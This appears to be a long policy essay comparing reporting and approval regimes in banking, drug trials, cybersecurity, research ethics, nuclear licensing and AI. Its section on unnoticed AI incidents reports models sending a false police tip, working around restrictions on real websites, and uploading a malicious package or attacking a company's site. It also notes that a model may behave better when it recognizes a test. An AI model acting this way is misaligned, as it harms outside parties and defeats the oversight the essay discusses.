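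These numbers make more sense if the reports have two uses. One is as an alarm, meant to make somebody look at a person they weren't already looking at. Every extra report makes that less likely, and this is the use Takáts models. In Mondaq's *SAR quality over quantity*, a law enforcement official who has to sort incoming reports quickly says, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." The other use is as an archive that investigators search by name, where a million irrelevant reports do little harm. The American system seems to work fairly well as an archive and much less well as an alarm.

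Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential Italian data to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These banks were probably still below the point in the model where more pressure makes reports less informative, so the inspections made them look harder for suspicious transactions.

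American regulators are now trying to reduce the pressure. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, explains that a bank doesn't have to report a customer merely because a cash transaction came close to $10,000, write down why it decided not to report something, or review an account again after every report. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time many people came to believe that the repeat reviews were required, though no legislator or regulator ever voted to require them.

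A proposed rule from April 2026 goes further and would mostly reserve serious penalties for banks with "significant or systemic failures". JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the proposal's acknowledgment that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. The rule is close to Takáts's first remedy, since it would lower the penalty a bank can expect for one missed transfer. But Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) shows that the agencies were still working from proposals in October, and in August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty ever for a broker-dealer. That case was about willful violations, so it doesn't contradict the proposal, but it may still worry compliance officers.

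The proposal leaves the dollar thresholds unchanged, which annoyed the committee. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000. Congress and FinCEN have not changed that figure in over fifty years, while inflation has pushed more and more ordinary transactions above it. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that law enforcement accessed about 5.4 percent of those cash reports in FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023.

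AI could make the reporting problem worse. In the model, cheaper filing lowers the fine at which a bank reports everything, and Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would have this effect. Reports still take a long time to file. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that puts the time per report at 21.41 hours, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. If AI agents cut that to a few minutes, banks would lose one of their main reasons to limit their filings, and Thomson Reuters already expects AI agents to cause a surge.

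### Urgent safety reports from drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to fix over-reporting by explaining more clearly which reports it wanted. A company testing a new drug must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The deadline is 15 days, or 7 if the patient died. The FDA's cancer and blood disease office alone received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year between 2006 and 2014.

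In 2010 the FDA issued a rule to reduce the number of useless adverse event reports. The rule clarified how companies should judge whether a drug caused an event. For events that are hard to interpret individually, it required them to analyze the cases together before reporting. Senior FDA officials expected fewer and better reports.

Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, checked a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found that only 22, about one in seven, were informative. Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, reports that more than half described reactions the company had already listed as expected. Only 38 met all three criteria for an urgent report, and 16 of those described events that doctors anticipated. Companies were sending slightly more reports in total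 than before the rule.

The sample shows that clarifying a rule may not be enough, though it is small, comes from one office, and doesn't show that reviewers missed a dangerous drug because of uninformative reports. Jarow and colleagues attribute the over-reporting to fear of liability, different rules in different countries, and uncertainty about when a group of cases becomes reportable. Fear of liability is the mechanism Takáts describes. The 2010 rule let companies leave reports out, but a company that left out the wrong one could still end up in court.

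### One cyberattack, many forms

Cyber incidents create another kind of excess, because companies report the same event repeatedly. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies. A bank has 36 hours to notify its main regulator of a serious incident. If it is publicly traded, it also has four business days to tell investors after deciding that the incident is material.

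Duplicate reports mostly add overhead. They don't hide an attack the way junk reports hide a suspicious transfer, but the people who understand the attack have to explain it to several agencies while they are still trying to stop it. The department recommended common definitions, common deadlines and a shared form. The EU plans a single reporting point for similar reasons.

Congress had already passed a law in 2022 meant to help. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a major incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They will be able to skip the report if they have sent a substantially similar one to another agency that has agreed to share it. But CISA first had to write the detailed rule. It published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and put the final version off to May 2026. More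 than three years after the law passed, companies had a draft rule and a set of recommendations but no common form.

### Four sets of AI incident rules

AI developers are at the start of the same process. From January, the largest will have to follow four sets of incident rules.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
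| New York | Close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Close to California's | Close to New York's | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious security breach, including theft of weights; violations of fundamental rights | From 2 days for infrastructure to 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

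If a large American developer discovered on Monday, February 1, 2027, that thieves had copied the weights of its best model, and nobody had been hurt, it would have until Saturday to send a first report under the EU Code. It probably wouldn't have to report the theft to the three states, because under California's definition a theft counts only once it leads to death or injury.

On February 22 the developer learns that criminals used the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient died. New York's report is due on February 25, and Illinois's at about the same time. A report on the death is due to the EU by March 4 and to California by March 9. If the attack is still putting patients in danger, California's law gives the developer 24 hours to warn the authorities. The EU also expects an update at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report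 within 60 days of that.

The European report is the valuable one because it arrives more than two weeks before the patient's death comes to light, when hospitals could still have prepared for an attack. New York's report adds speed, since it reaches a government twelve days before California's deadline. Illinois's report takes the company about as much work as each of the others but adds very little unless the hospital is in Illinois.

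These reporting duties are unlikely to overwhelm a regulator with useless reports. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, the state triggers are narrow, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. In a doubtful case, a developer also has more reason than a bank to keep quiet, because reporting could damage its reputation. In Takáts's model, the fines AI companies face are probably much closer to too low than to too high.

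### Incidents that nobody noticed

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

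Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, describes several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

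The two-month delay in Philadelphia happened because the police didn't know the tip was false and the only company that could have told them hadn't noticed, not because there were too many reports. If the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it, the delay could have seriously harmed that person.

The incident rules would probably not have helped either. Nobody died, and a false tip to the police is far from a catastrophic risk, so it falls outside California's definition. It also seems unlikely to count as serious harm under the European one. The public found out because Anthropic chose to publish.

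Even when an incident qualifies, a developer that never looks for it may never face a deadline, because California's 15 days run from discovery and New York's 72 hours from the developer's own determination. A developer that searches its records carefully will find incidents and have to report them. A higher fine for failing to report known incidents could therefore push developers to avoid finding them. In Takáts's model, a higher fine pushes the bank to look, because the bank is fined for unreported laundering whether or not it looked.

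Searching the records for incidents is also difficult. Anthropic's August risk report counted three hacking incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search that produced a count of four. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's own records contained every action, but nobody noticed at the time.

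Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Suppose an automated monitor catches all four but also raises a false alarm on one harmless transcript in 100,000, which would be a very good rate. Staff would have to review about 4,800 false alarms, or 1,200 for each real incident. So a developer can have too many alerts while the government gets too few reports, and a law requiring developers to report every alert would just shift the work of sorting them to the government.

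It might be better for developers to report dangerous events at once and put minor ones, such as the false tip, into a periodic summary with counts and a few examples, much as the FDA wanted companies to analyze unclear cases in groups. California's quarterly summaries could include these minor incidents, though they now cover only catastrophic risk from internal use. Regulators could also ask how a developer searches for incidents and how long it takes to find them. An outside evaluator could test the answer by having a model do something harmless but forbidden, without telling the monitoring team, and timing how long the team takes to notice.

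## Review boards and pre-approval: the cost of waiting

Incident reports reach a regulator after something has gone wrong. A body that must approve projects before they start can prevent the harm, but every project has to wait for its answer, including those that would save lives.

An approval body can let through something harmful, or it can hold back something that would have protected people. Both mistakes can kill, but the first is much easier to notice. If a harmful drug goes on sale, doctors can identify the injured patients and a legislature can ask who approved it. If a good drug goes on sale a year late, nobody can tell which of the patients who died that year it would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has good reason to ask for one more study.

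Occasionally, people waiting for an approval know what they are missing. In the 1980s, people with AIDS knew that experimental drugs existed, and in 1988 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand access to them. The agency later created faster routes to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases.

### Weighing harm avoided against harm from delay

Suppose a board reviews 100 medical projects. Five are dangerous and would each kill 20 people. Ten are valuable, and each would save two lives a month once it started. The other 85 make no difference to anyone's survival. The review is worth its delay if

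k × H > m × b × d

where k is the number of dangerous projects it stops, H the deaths each would have caused, m the number of valuable projects, b the lives each saves per month and d the delay in months. If the board stops four of the five dangerous projects, it saves 80 lives. Each month of delay costs 20, so the board does more good than harm if it takes less than four months.

A second board that catches half of the dangerous projects the first one misses would save ten lives on average. If it starts when the first board finishes and takes another month, 20 people would die in the meantime, so it would do more harm than good. If both boards work at the same time and take equally long, the second adds no delay and is worth having.

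Real numbers are hard to find. In the United States, institutional review boards, committees mostly based at universities, approve research on people. Simon Whitney, a physician who criticizes these boards, describes deaths from delayed research as a cost "hidden in plain sight". He and the law professor Carl Schneider tried to count them for ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s of drugs against blood clots after heart attacks. British doctors could enroll a patient after a brief conversation, while American patients had to sign a long form, and American hospitals recruited much more slowly. Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial would have finished eight months sooner if the US had recruited at the British pace. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, gives their calculation:

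19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% take-up

They put the total at 6,538 lives, slightly less than these rounded inputs give.

Hunter objects that some, and perhaps most, of this delay came from asking for informed consent, which researchers should do even if no board requires it. ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and delaying those trials causes no deaths. Both objections are good reasons not to apply the figure to review boards in general.

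Hunter also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so boards barely reduce the total amount of research. That is probably true, but each result still arrives later. If a hospital gets every new treatment two months late, it eventually gets just as many treatments, but some of its patients die during the delay. In New South Wales, Australia, applications spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 back with the researchers.

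The benefits of ethics review are just as hard to count. American boards owe much of their authority to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, but when a board prevents a similar study, there are no victims to count. Hunter finds only indirect evidence of what boards prevent, mostly from their letters to researchers, and most of the harms in those letters were fairly minor. Federal agencies had not examined whether the boards are effective when GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) called on them to do so.

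### The Michigan intensive-care project

Doctors in intensive care often put a thin tube, called a catheter, into one of a patient's large veins. If bacteria get in with it, the infection can be fatal. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* cites an estimate of 82,000 such infections a year in intensive care, with up to 28,000 deaths.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Michigan's hospital association tried to prevent catheter infections with a five-item checklist. Doctors were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, prefer a vein near the collarbone and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed. The project also trained staff and gave each unit regular figures on its infections.

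In *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported that the average infection rate across 103 ICUs fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 about a year and a half later. Within three months, the typical unit had no infections. After statistical adjustment, the overall reduction was 66 percent.

Johns Hopkins had classified the project as exempt from full ethics review. In July 2007, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided this was wrong. OHRP (2007), a later letter, repeats the findings that the project was research on human subjects, that the subjects included hospital staff as well as patients, and that the university had failed to ensure proper review or consent. Johns Hopkins told the lead researcher to suspend the project. The Michigan hospitals stopped collecting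 data and could not resume until a board approved.

*Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse* quotes a newspaper article in which the surgeon Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous." Gawande wrote that Johns Hopkins also had to halt its plans to extend the program to hospitals in New Jersey and Rhode Island.

On February 14, 2008, the office let the work resume. In its letter (OHRP, 2008), it reasoned that the checklist had become standard care in Michigan and that Johns Hopkins was receiving only anonymous data, so the hospitals were no longer doing research on human subjects. It also said that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent.

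O'Reilly (2008) reported that many people saw this as a reversal. The office's director disagreed, telling The Hospitalist (*Boost QI Research*) that the office would still advise hospitals to treat a similar new study as research unless the rules changed, though it was reviewing whether they needed to change. An ethicist in the same article thought a study with an identical design might get into trouble again.

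Nobody has shown that the suspension killed anyone. It lasted a few months, and by January the hospitals were using the checklist as ordinary care. The more likely harm was that other states got the program later. The missing data may have mattered too. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes regular infection figures as one of the things that probably made the project work.

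The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The Michigan study had no comparison group, though a later randomized trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the program improved faster than others. Units in a similar program in England reached almost the same infection rate as Michigan's, but units still waiting to join were improving just as fast. England had already promoted the same practices for years. Some staff saw the program as one more order from above and made little effort with it.

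The office's reading of its rules was defensible, and the university could have avoided the dispute by asking for the quick review at the start. Even so, the office intervened after the project had shown large benefits and no obvious harm to patients, and it later accepted that a much lighter check would probably have been enough. The downside of waiting was unusually visible because the researchers had published their results before the office intervened, whereas hardly anyone outside Michigan would have heard of the project if a board had held it up in 2003.

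### Many boards and one protocol

A large study may need approval from every hospital that takes part, even though each board reads the same written plan, or protocol. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes one protocol that went to 68 hospitals. Approval took from 1 to 303 days, and expedited reviews, which are meant to be quicker, took longer than full ones. An expert in the article attributes much of the variation to boards that don't know the regulations well, though some variation makes sense because hospitals serve different patients.

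*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through 35 review boards. Four boards asked for a change to the study itself, and 15 asked for changes to the consent documents. About a third of the consent changes concerned grammar, wording or readability. The boards at the two coordinating hospitals, which reviewed first, asked for 19 and 15 changes, while no later board asked for more than ten. Factory inspectors similarly find the most on their first visit. The number of changes doesn't measure the value of the later boards, though, because clearer consent forms help patients and one change to a protocol could prevent a serious injury.

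Review can take less time than the steps before and after it. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, boards at 14 sites took about 14 days on average to approve a hospital improvement study. The sites had taken 45 days to submit their applications and needed another 30 after approval to begin, so abolishing the boards would have removed only about a sixth of the total time.

### One board for all the hospitals

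Sharing a board looks like an easy way to remove duplicate reviews. The National Cancer Institute tried it early with an optional central board for hospitals. According to Technology Networks' *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials*, hospitals that used it finished their reviews about 34 days faster and saved about six hours of research staff time and $717 per study. In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health began requiring a single board for most of the multi-site research it funds, and a broader federal rule followed.

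The results since then have been disappointing. *The efficiency of single institutional review board review* compared trials at the same six main sites before and after the change. The average time for initial review fell from 66.7 to 24.0 days, but the whole approval process lengthened to 111 or 123 days. Each institution still had to approve some parts itself, often the wording of the consent form.

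Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues (2019) reported a better result on speed in *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*. Thirteen sites that used a shared review got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days at the one site that kept its own. The comparison is very small, and the shared review still cost more than the estimates for local review.

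Hospitals that hand over their ethics review to a shared board remain responsible for research on their premises, so they still have to check that the investigators are competent and that the pharmacy can supply the drugs. Many use the ethics application to trigger those checks. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report from a workshop of specialists that some hospitals repeat the entire review. Research teams have become go-betweens for the shared board and all the hospitals, a job that few of them have the training or money to do. For low-risk studies, which most local boards approve in under two weeks, shared review can be more work than local review.

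A shared board can work better when the same hospitals use it repeatedly. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, describe a board that has approved 17 trials for a national stroke network and refined its methods, though several of them work at the university that runs the board. The FDA has been slower to change. In July, Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still listed a single-board rule for FDA-regulated trials as only a possibility.

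These studies measured time and money but did not compare injuries to participants, so they don't show whether sharing a board made research safer or more dangerous. Green and colleagues warn that a distant board may approve something that breaks a state's law, or mistake an unusual local treatment for standard care. If a shared board misses a danger, every hospital that relies on it may miss it too.

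### Thalidomide and the price of slower drugs

The best-known success of pre-approval is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe.

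Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Under the old law, an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, because that drug's problem was safety, and Kelsey had already kept it off the market under the old law.

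The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law in a 1973 article. About 40 new drugs a year reached the US market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it. He found that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, with a net loss comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

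Critics doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. Many of the missing drugs may have been minor variations on existing ones, and Peltzman inferred how well drugs worked from how they sold, which assumes that doctors soon learn which ones work. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the US with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain. If the US number would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

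Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. One of their explanations is the "cautious regulator" problem, in which regulators demand more evidence after each drug disaster and seldom relax the demand when the danger has passed.

Scannell and colleagues gave equal prominence to explanations other than regulation. A new drug has to improve on the good, cheap drugs that already exist, which gets harder every year. Companies also spent too freely and relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against single biological targets. The decline was steady from 1950 on, with no obvious break in 1962, so regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of the whole decline. It also seems to have stopped around 2010, although companies still have to prove that their drugs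 are safe and effective.

An approval body can also become faster without dropping a requirement. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* describes two Chicago economists' study of a program to speed up reviews. They estimated its benefits at $18 billion to $31 billion and its harm at 55,600 lost years of life, worth $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest benefit estimate exceeds the highest harm estimate, but only by $1.4 billion, and that harm estimate already values a year of life at about $300,000.

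### Government access before an AI release

American AI developers don't need the government's permission to release a model. The White House briefly considered a policy closer to pre-approval after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. CSIS reports that Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, and that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe".

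President Trump withdrew an early version of his AI executive order over concerns that it could make American AI companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that the voluntary version he signed in June allows up to 30 days of government access, rather than the 90 officials had considered. The Commerce Department's testing center, which has its own agreements with developers, focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

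The government has no power to refuse a release, so the 30 days are useful only if the developer uses the results to strengthen its safeguards or if other people prepare for the model.

A model like Mythos can help attackers break into software and defenders repair it. A restricted release is meant to give the defenders a head start. Under the June order, developers can work with the government to choose trusted partners, who get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. But Taft describes the government's 30 days as coming before the partners' access, so the defenders may have to wait too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before broader release, which could let the defenders start sooner.

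Whether waiting helps could depend on who gets access first. Suppose defenders need 60 days with a model to find and repair the worst flaws in their software, and attackers will have an equally capable model from another source in 90 days. If defenders get access at once, they finish a month early. If the government reviews the model for 30 days first, they finish just in time. With a 90-day review, they would start on the same day as the attackers, and their systems would be exposed for two months. Keeping the model from the general public during that time still helps, because it gives attackers one less source. Testing the model while trusted partners use it would avoid most of the harm from delay, provided that the partners can keep it secure.

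On June 12, the government also issued an export directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. That keeps the models from some foreign attackers, but also from a security team at a European hospital that runs the same vulnerable software.

Delay can also hold back a safety fix. If a company finds a jailbreak and has to wait a month for permission to install a better filter, the jailbreak keeps working for that month. Delay can also hold back a new model that resists misuse better than the one on sale. An AI approval rule would therefore need a quick route for changes that only strengthen safeguards, with a later check to confirm that this is all they did. It would also need to define such changes clearly, or companies and officials could end up arguing over what qualifies, as Johns Hopkins did over what counted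 as research.

### Drugs can be withdrawn

The comparison with medicine fails most clearly when a company publishes a model's weights. A regulator can take a drug off the market if it turns out to be dangerous, and a company can switch off or repair a model that runs on its own servers. But once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall every copy, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

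Suppose a product has a fault that causes ten deaths a month and takes six months to discover. If the company can then withdraw the product, about 60 people die. If the product is a set of published weights, which the company can't withdraw, and defenses take five years to build, 600 people die. In the formula for the review board, H is ten times as large, so a review that reliably caught such a fault could justify ten times the delay. This is a strong reason to treat publishing weights differently from a release the company can reverse.

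A new drug may be the only treatment for a disease, while the users of a delayed AI model can usually carry on with the previous one. Most short delays to AI releases should therefore do little harm to safety. The exceptions are models far better than anything defenders already have, which are also the models a government has most reason to test.

A month of testing an AI model may produce much less evidence than a drug trial. A trial can compare deaths among patients who received the drug with deaths among those who didn't. Evaluators can't run a similar experiment on a rare catastrophe, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Delaying a release also does nothing about a model that the company already uses internally, or whose weights somebody steals while the government is testing it.

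## Nuclear licensing: why requirements pile up

Approvals can also take longer over the years because the approval body tends to check more things. Legal scholars call this build-up of rules *regulatory accretion*, and it happens because governments add rules more easily than they remove them. American nuclear power is a useful comparison for AI because its regulators, like those for AI, worry most about rare catastrophes, and because people have argued for almost fifty years over whether its rules made reactors safer or only more expensive.

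### How rules accumulate

Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, give several reasons why governments keep adding rules. Legislators pass laws in response to new problems. When companies find a way around a rule, the agency adds another to close the gap. A former head of enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained that industry lawyers will "drive a truck through" a simple regulation the first time anyone tries to enforce it, so officials try to specify everything in advance. Companies sometimes ask for rules themselves, to be sure of what the agency wants or to keep out competitors.

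Removing a rule is harder than adding one. The few who benefit from the rule will defend it, while everyone else loses too little from it to organize against it. A legislator can boast about a new law but rarely about a repeal. The agency also has to give the courts a reasoned explanation for the change. When California officials tried to cut back their rules on canning low-acid food, some of which dated from 1925, experts argued for a year. Then industry wanted changes, lawyers rewrote the text in terms nobody would accept, and health groups joined in. After three years, one official said they were hardly further along than when they started.

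Congress, the courts and several presidents have tried to slow new rules by making agencies study the effects first. Ruhl and Salzman think these requirements probably limit the buildup of rules more than anything else does. But an agency that finds rulemaking too slow may issue guidance instead, and companies often treat guidance as binding, as banks did with a suggestion to review suspicious accounts every 90 days. The required studies also slow repeals. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes the result as a "sedimentary accretion of requirements" on the agencies themselves. Judges and legislators couldn't follow increasingly technical decisions, so they added procedures, which weakened the agencies without giving the public more control. An AI regulator could become slow in this way before it had written many rules of its own.

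Ruhl and Salzman's more original claim is that a large number of rules causes trouble even if every rule is good. They imagine a kingdom where each rule is clear, fairly made and worth its cost. People there still have to learn the rules and work to follow them. They also face what Ruhl and Salzman call *system burdens*, which come from interactions between rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of rules more than quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict. Somebody has to check these pairs, even though most will never conflict.

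*Regulatory Improvement Commission* (Mandel and Carew, 2013) describes how a 1975 federal law affected later building codes. The law set common efficiency standards for appliances, partly to spare manufacturers from confusion. In 2008 a court blocked Albuquerque's green building code because it conflicted with that law, but in 2012 a court in Washington State upheld a similar code because its wording didn't force builders to use more efficient appliances. The paper also describes "behavioral overload", in which managers have so many rules to follow that they put compliance before everything else. Mandel and Carew worry about lost innovation, but plant managers also have limited attention for safety.

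The evidence that accretion itself does harm is fairly limited. Mandel and Carew report that the federal rulebook grew from 71,224 pages in 1975 to 169,301 in 2011, but page counts don't measure whether the added rules were useful. In Ruhl and Salzman's survey of American environmental lawyers, 83 percent of those who advised businesses found it difficult or very difficult to assess whether a client was complying, and none found it easy. Ruhl and Salzman also reexamined a joint study by the EPA and the chemical industry of 47 enforcement cases, in which "human error" tied with problems in the rules and permits as the leading cause of violations. They suspect that accretion caused some of the errors. That is possible, but the study didn't test it, and fatigue can cause mistakes even when rules are simple.

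### A fire and the rules that followed

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire caused a serious common-cause failure, disabling several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, because their cables ran close together.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, responded in 1980 with a detailed fire rule. One option under the rule was to keep backup cables at least 20 feet apart. Many existing plants had cables that didn't meet the rule, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. In 2004 it offered a different approach based on each plant's actual fire risks, but kept the old rule for plants that preferred it. Inspectors then had to know which approach each plant had chosen and, if it had kept the old rule, which exemptions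 it held.

A single fire led to two sets of requirements and many exemptions, even though nobody acted foolishly after the candle started it. The danger was real, the exemptions were often sensible, and the newer approach was probably better.

### What the Kemeny Commission said

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though little radiation got out.

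President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident's causes. Its October 1979 report contains the best-known official statement that safety rules can make a technology less safe. It concluded that regulations as voluminous and complex as those then in force "can serve as a negative factor in nuclear safety". Utilities, their suppliers and the NRC put immense effort into making sure plants complied, and people had come to equate compliance with safety. The commission thought that only an "absorbing concern with safety" would make plants safe.

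According to the report, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and assumed that a plant able to survive that could handle anything smaller. The accident began with a small leak that operators didn't recognize. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that the same mistake could be disastrous at full power, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

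The commission also found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and then license each plant without solving it. The regulator itself was box-ticking, because applying the label completed the paperwork without removing the danger.

Opponents of regulation often quote the commission's line about voluminous rules without its recommendations. It recommended much better training for operators, a reorganized NRC under a single administrator, and an industry body that would set and police its own standards. It did not propose fewer rules as the remedy. Its finding is also a judgment based on one accident. The commission had good access to the people involved, but it didn't compare plants with more and fewer rules, so it couldn't say how large the negative effect was. The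 NRC responded to the accident with a long list of new requirements.

### What made reactors expensive

If rules pile up, their overhead should show in what reactors cost. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses their data to show that costs in the United States rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants that opened after Three Mile Island. Construction times rose from 40–60 months to 150–200 months or more. Over the same years, France built a standard series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and their costs rose only modestly.

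*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, presents the United States as an outlier because costs rose more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea. If so, something about American conditions made reactors expensive, and regulation is an obvious possible cause.

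Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, dispute almost all of this. They argue that leaving out interest hides much of the harm from slow construction. The French figures omit about €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs, and with interest the true total was €106 billion instead of €73 billion. South Korea's figures come from its own nuclear utility, and nobody has audited them independently. The data show costs rising almost everywhere else from the 1970s on. They agree that Three Mile Island led to more regulation and higher costs, but argue that the industry was already in trouble, because 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

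The objection about interest seems right to me, but it makes delay more important, and changing rules cause delay. The objection about other countries weakens the case against American regulators more, because if costs rose in places with quite different rules, part of the cause must be how people build reactors.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that American reactors of the same design got more expensive as companies built more of them. In three of the four designs they checked, the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The rest came from materials, equipment and labor for the plant itself.

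Some of the 72 percent was regulatory overhead. A 1988 government cost database lists four causes: the spread of safety rules and standards, designs that kept changing to meet them, work that crews had to redo, and managers preoccupied with inspectors. Eash-Gates and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed.

The direct construction cost of a containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. An estimated 30 percent or so of the increase came from safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. Changes in design and engineering account for about as much, and most of the remainder came from a decline in on-site performance that was not directly due to safety rules. In one survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. The workers attributed over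 a quarter of that time to missing tools and materials.

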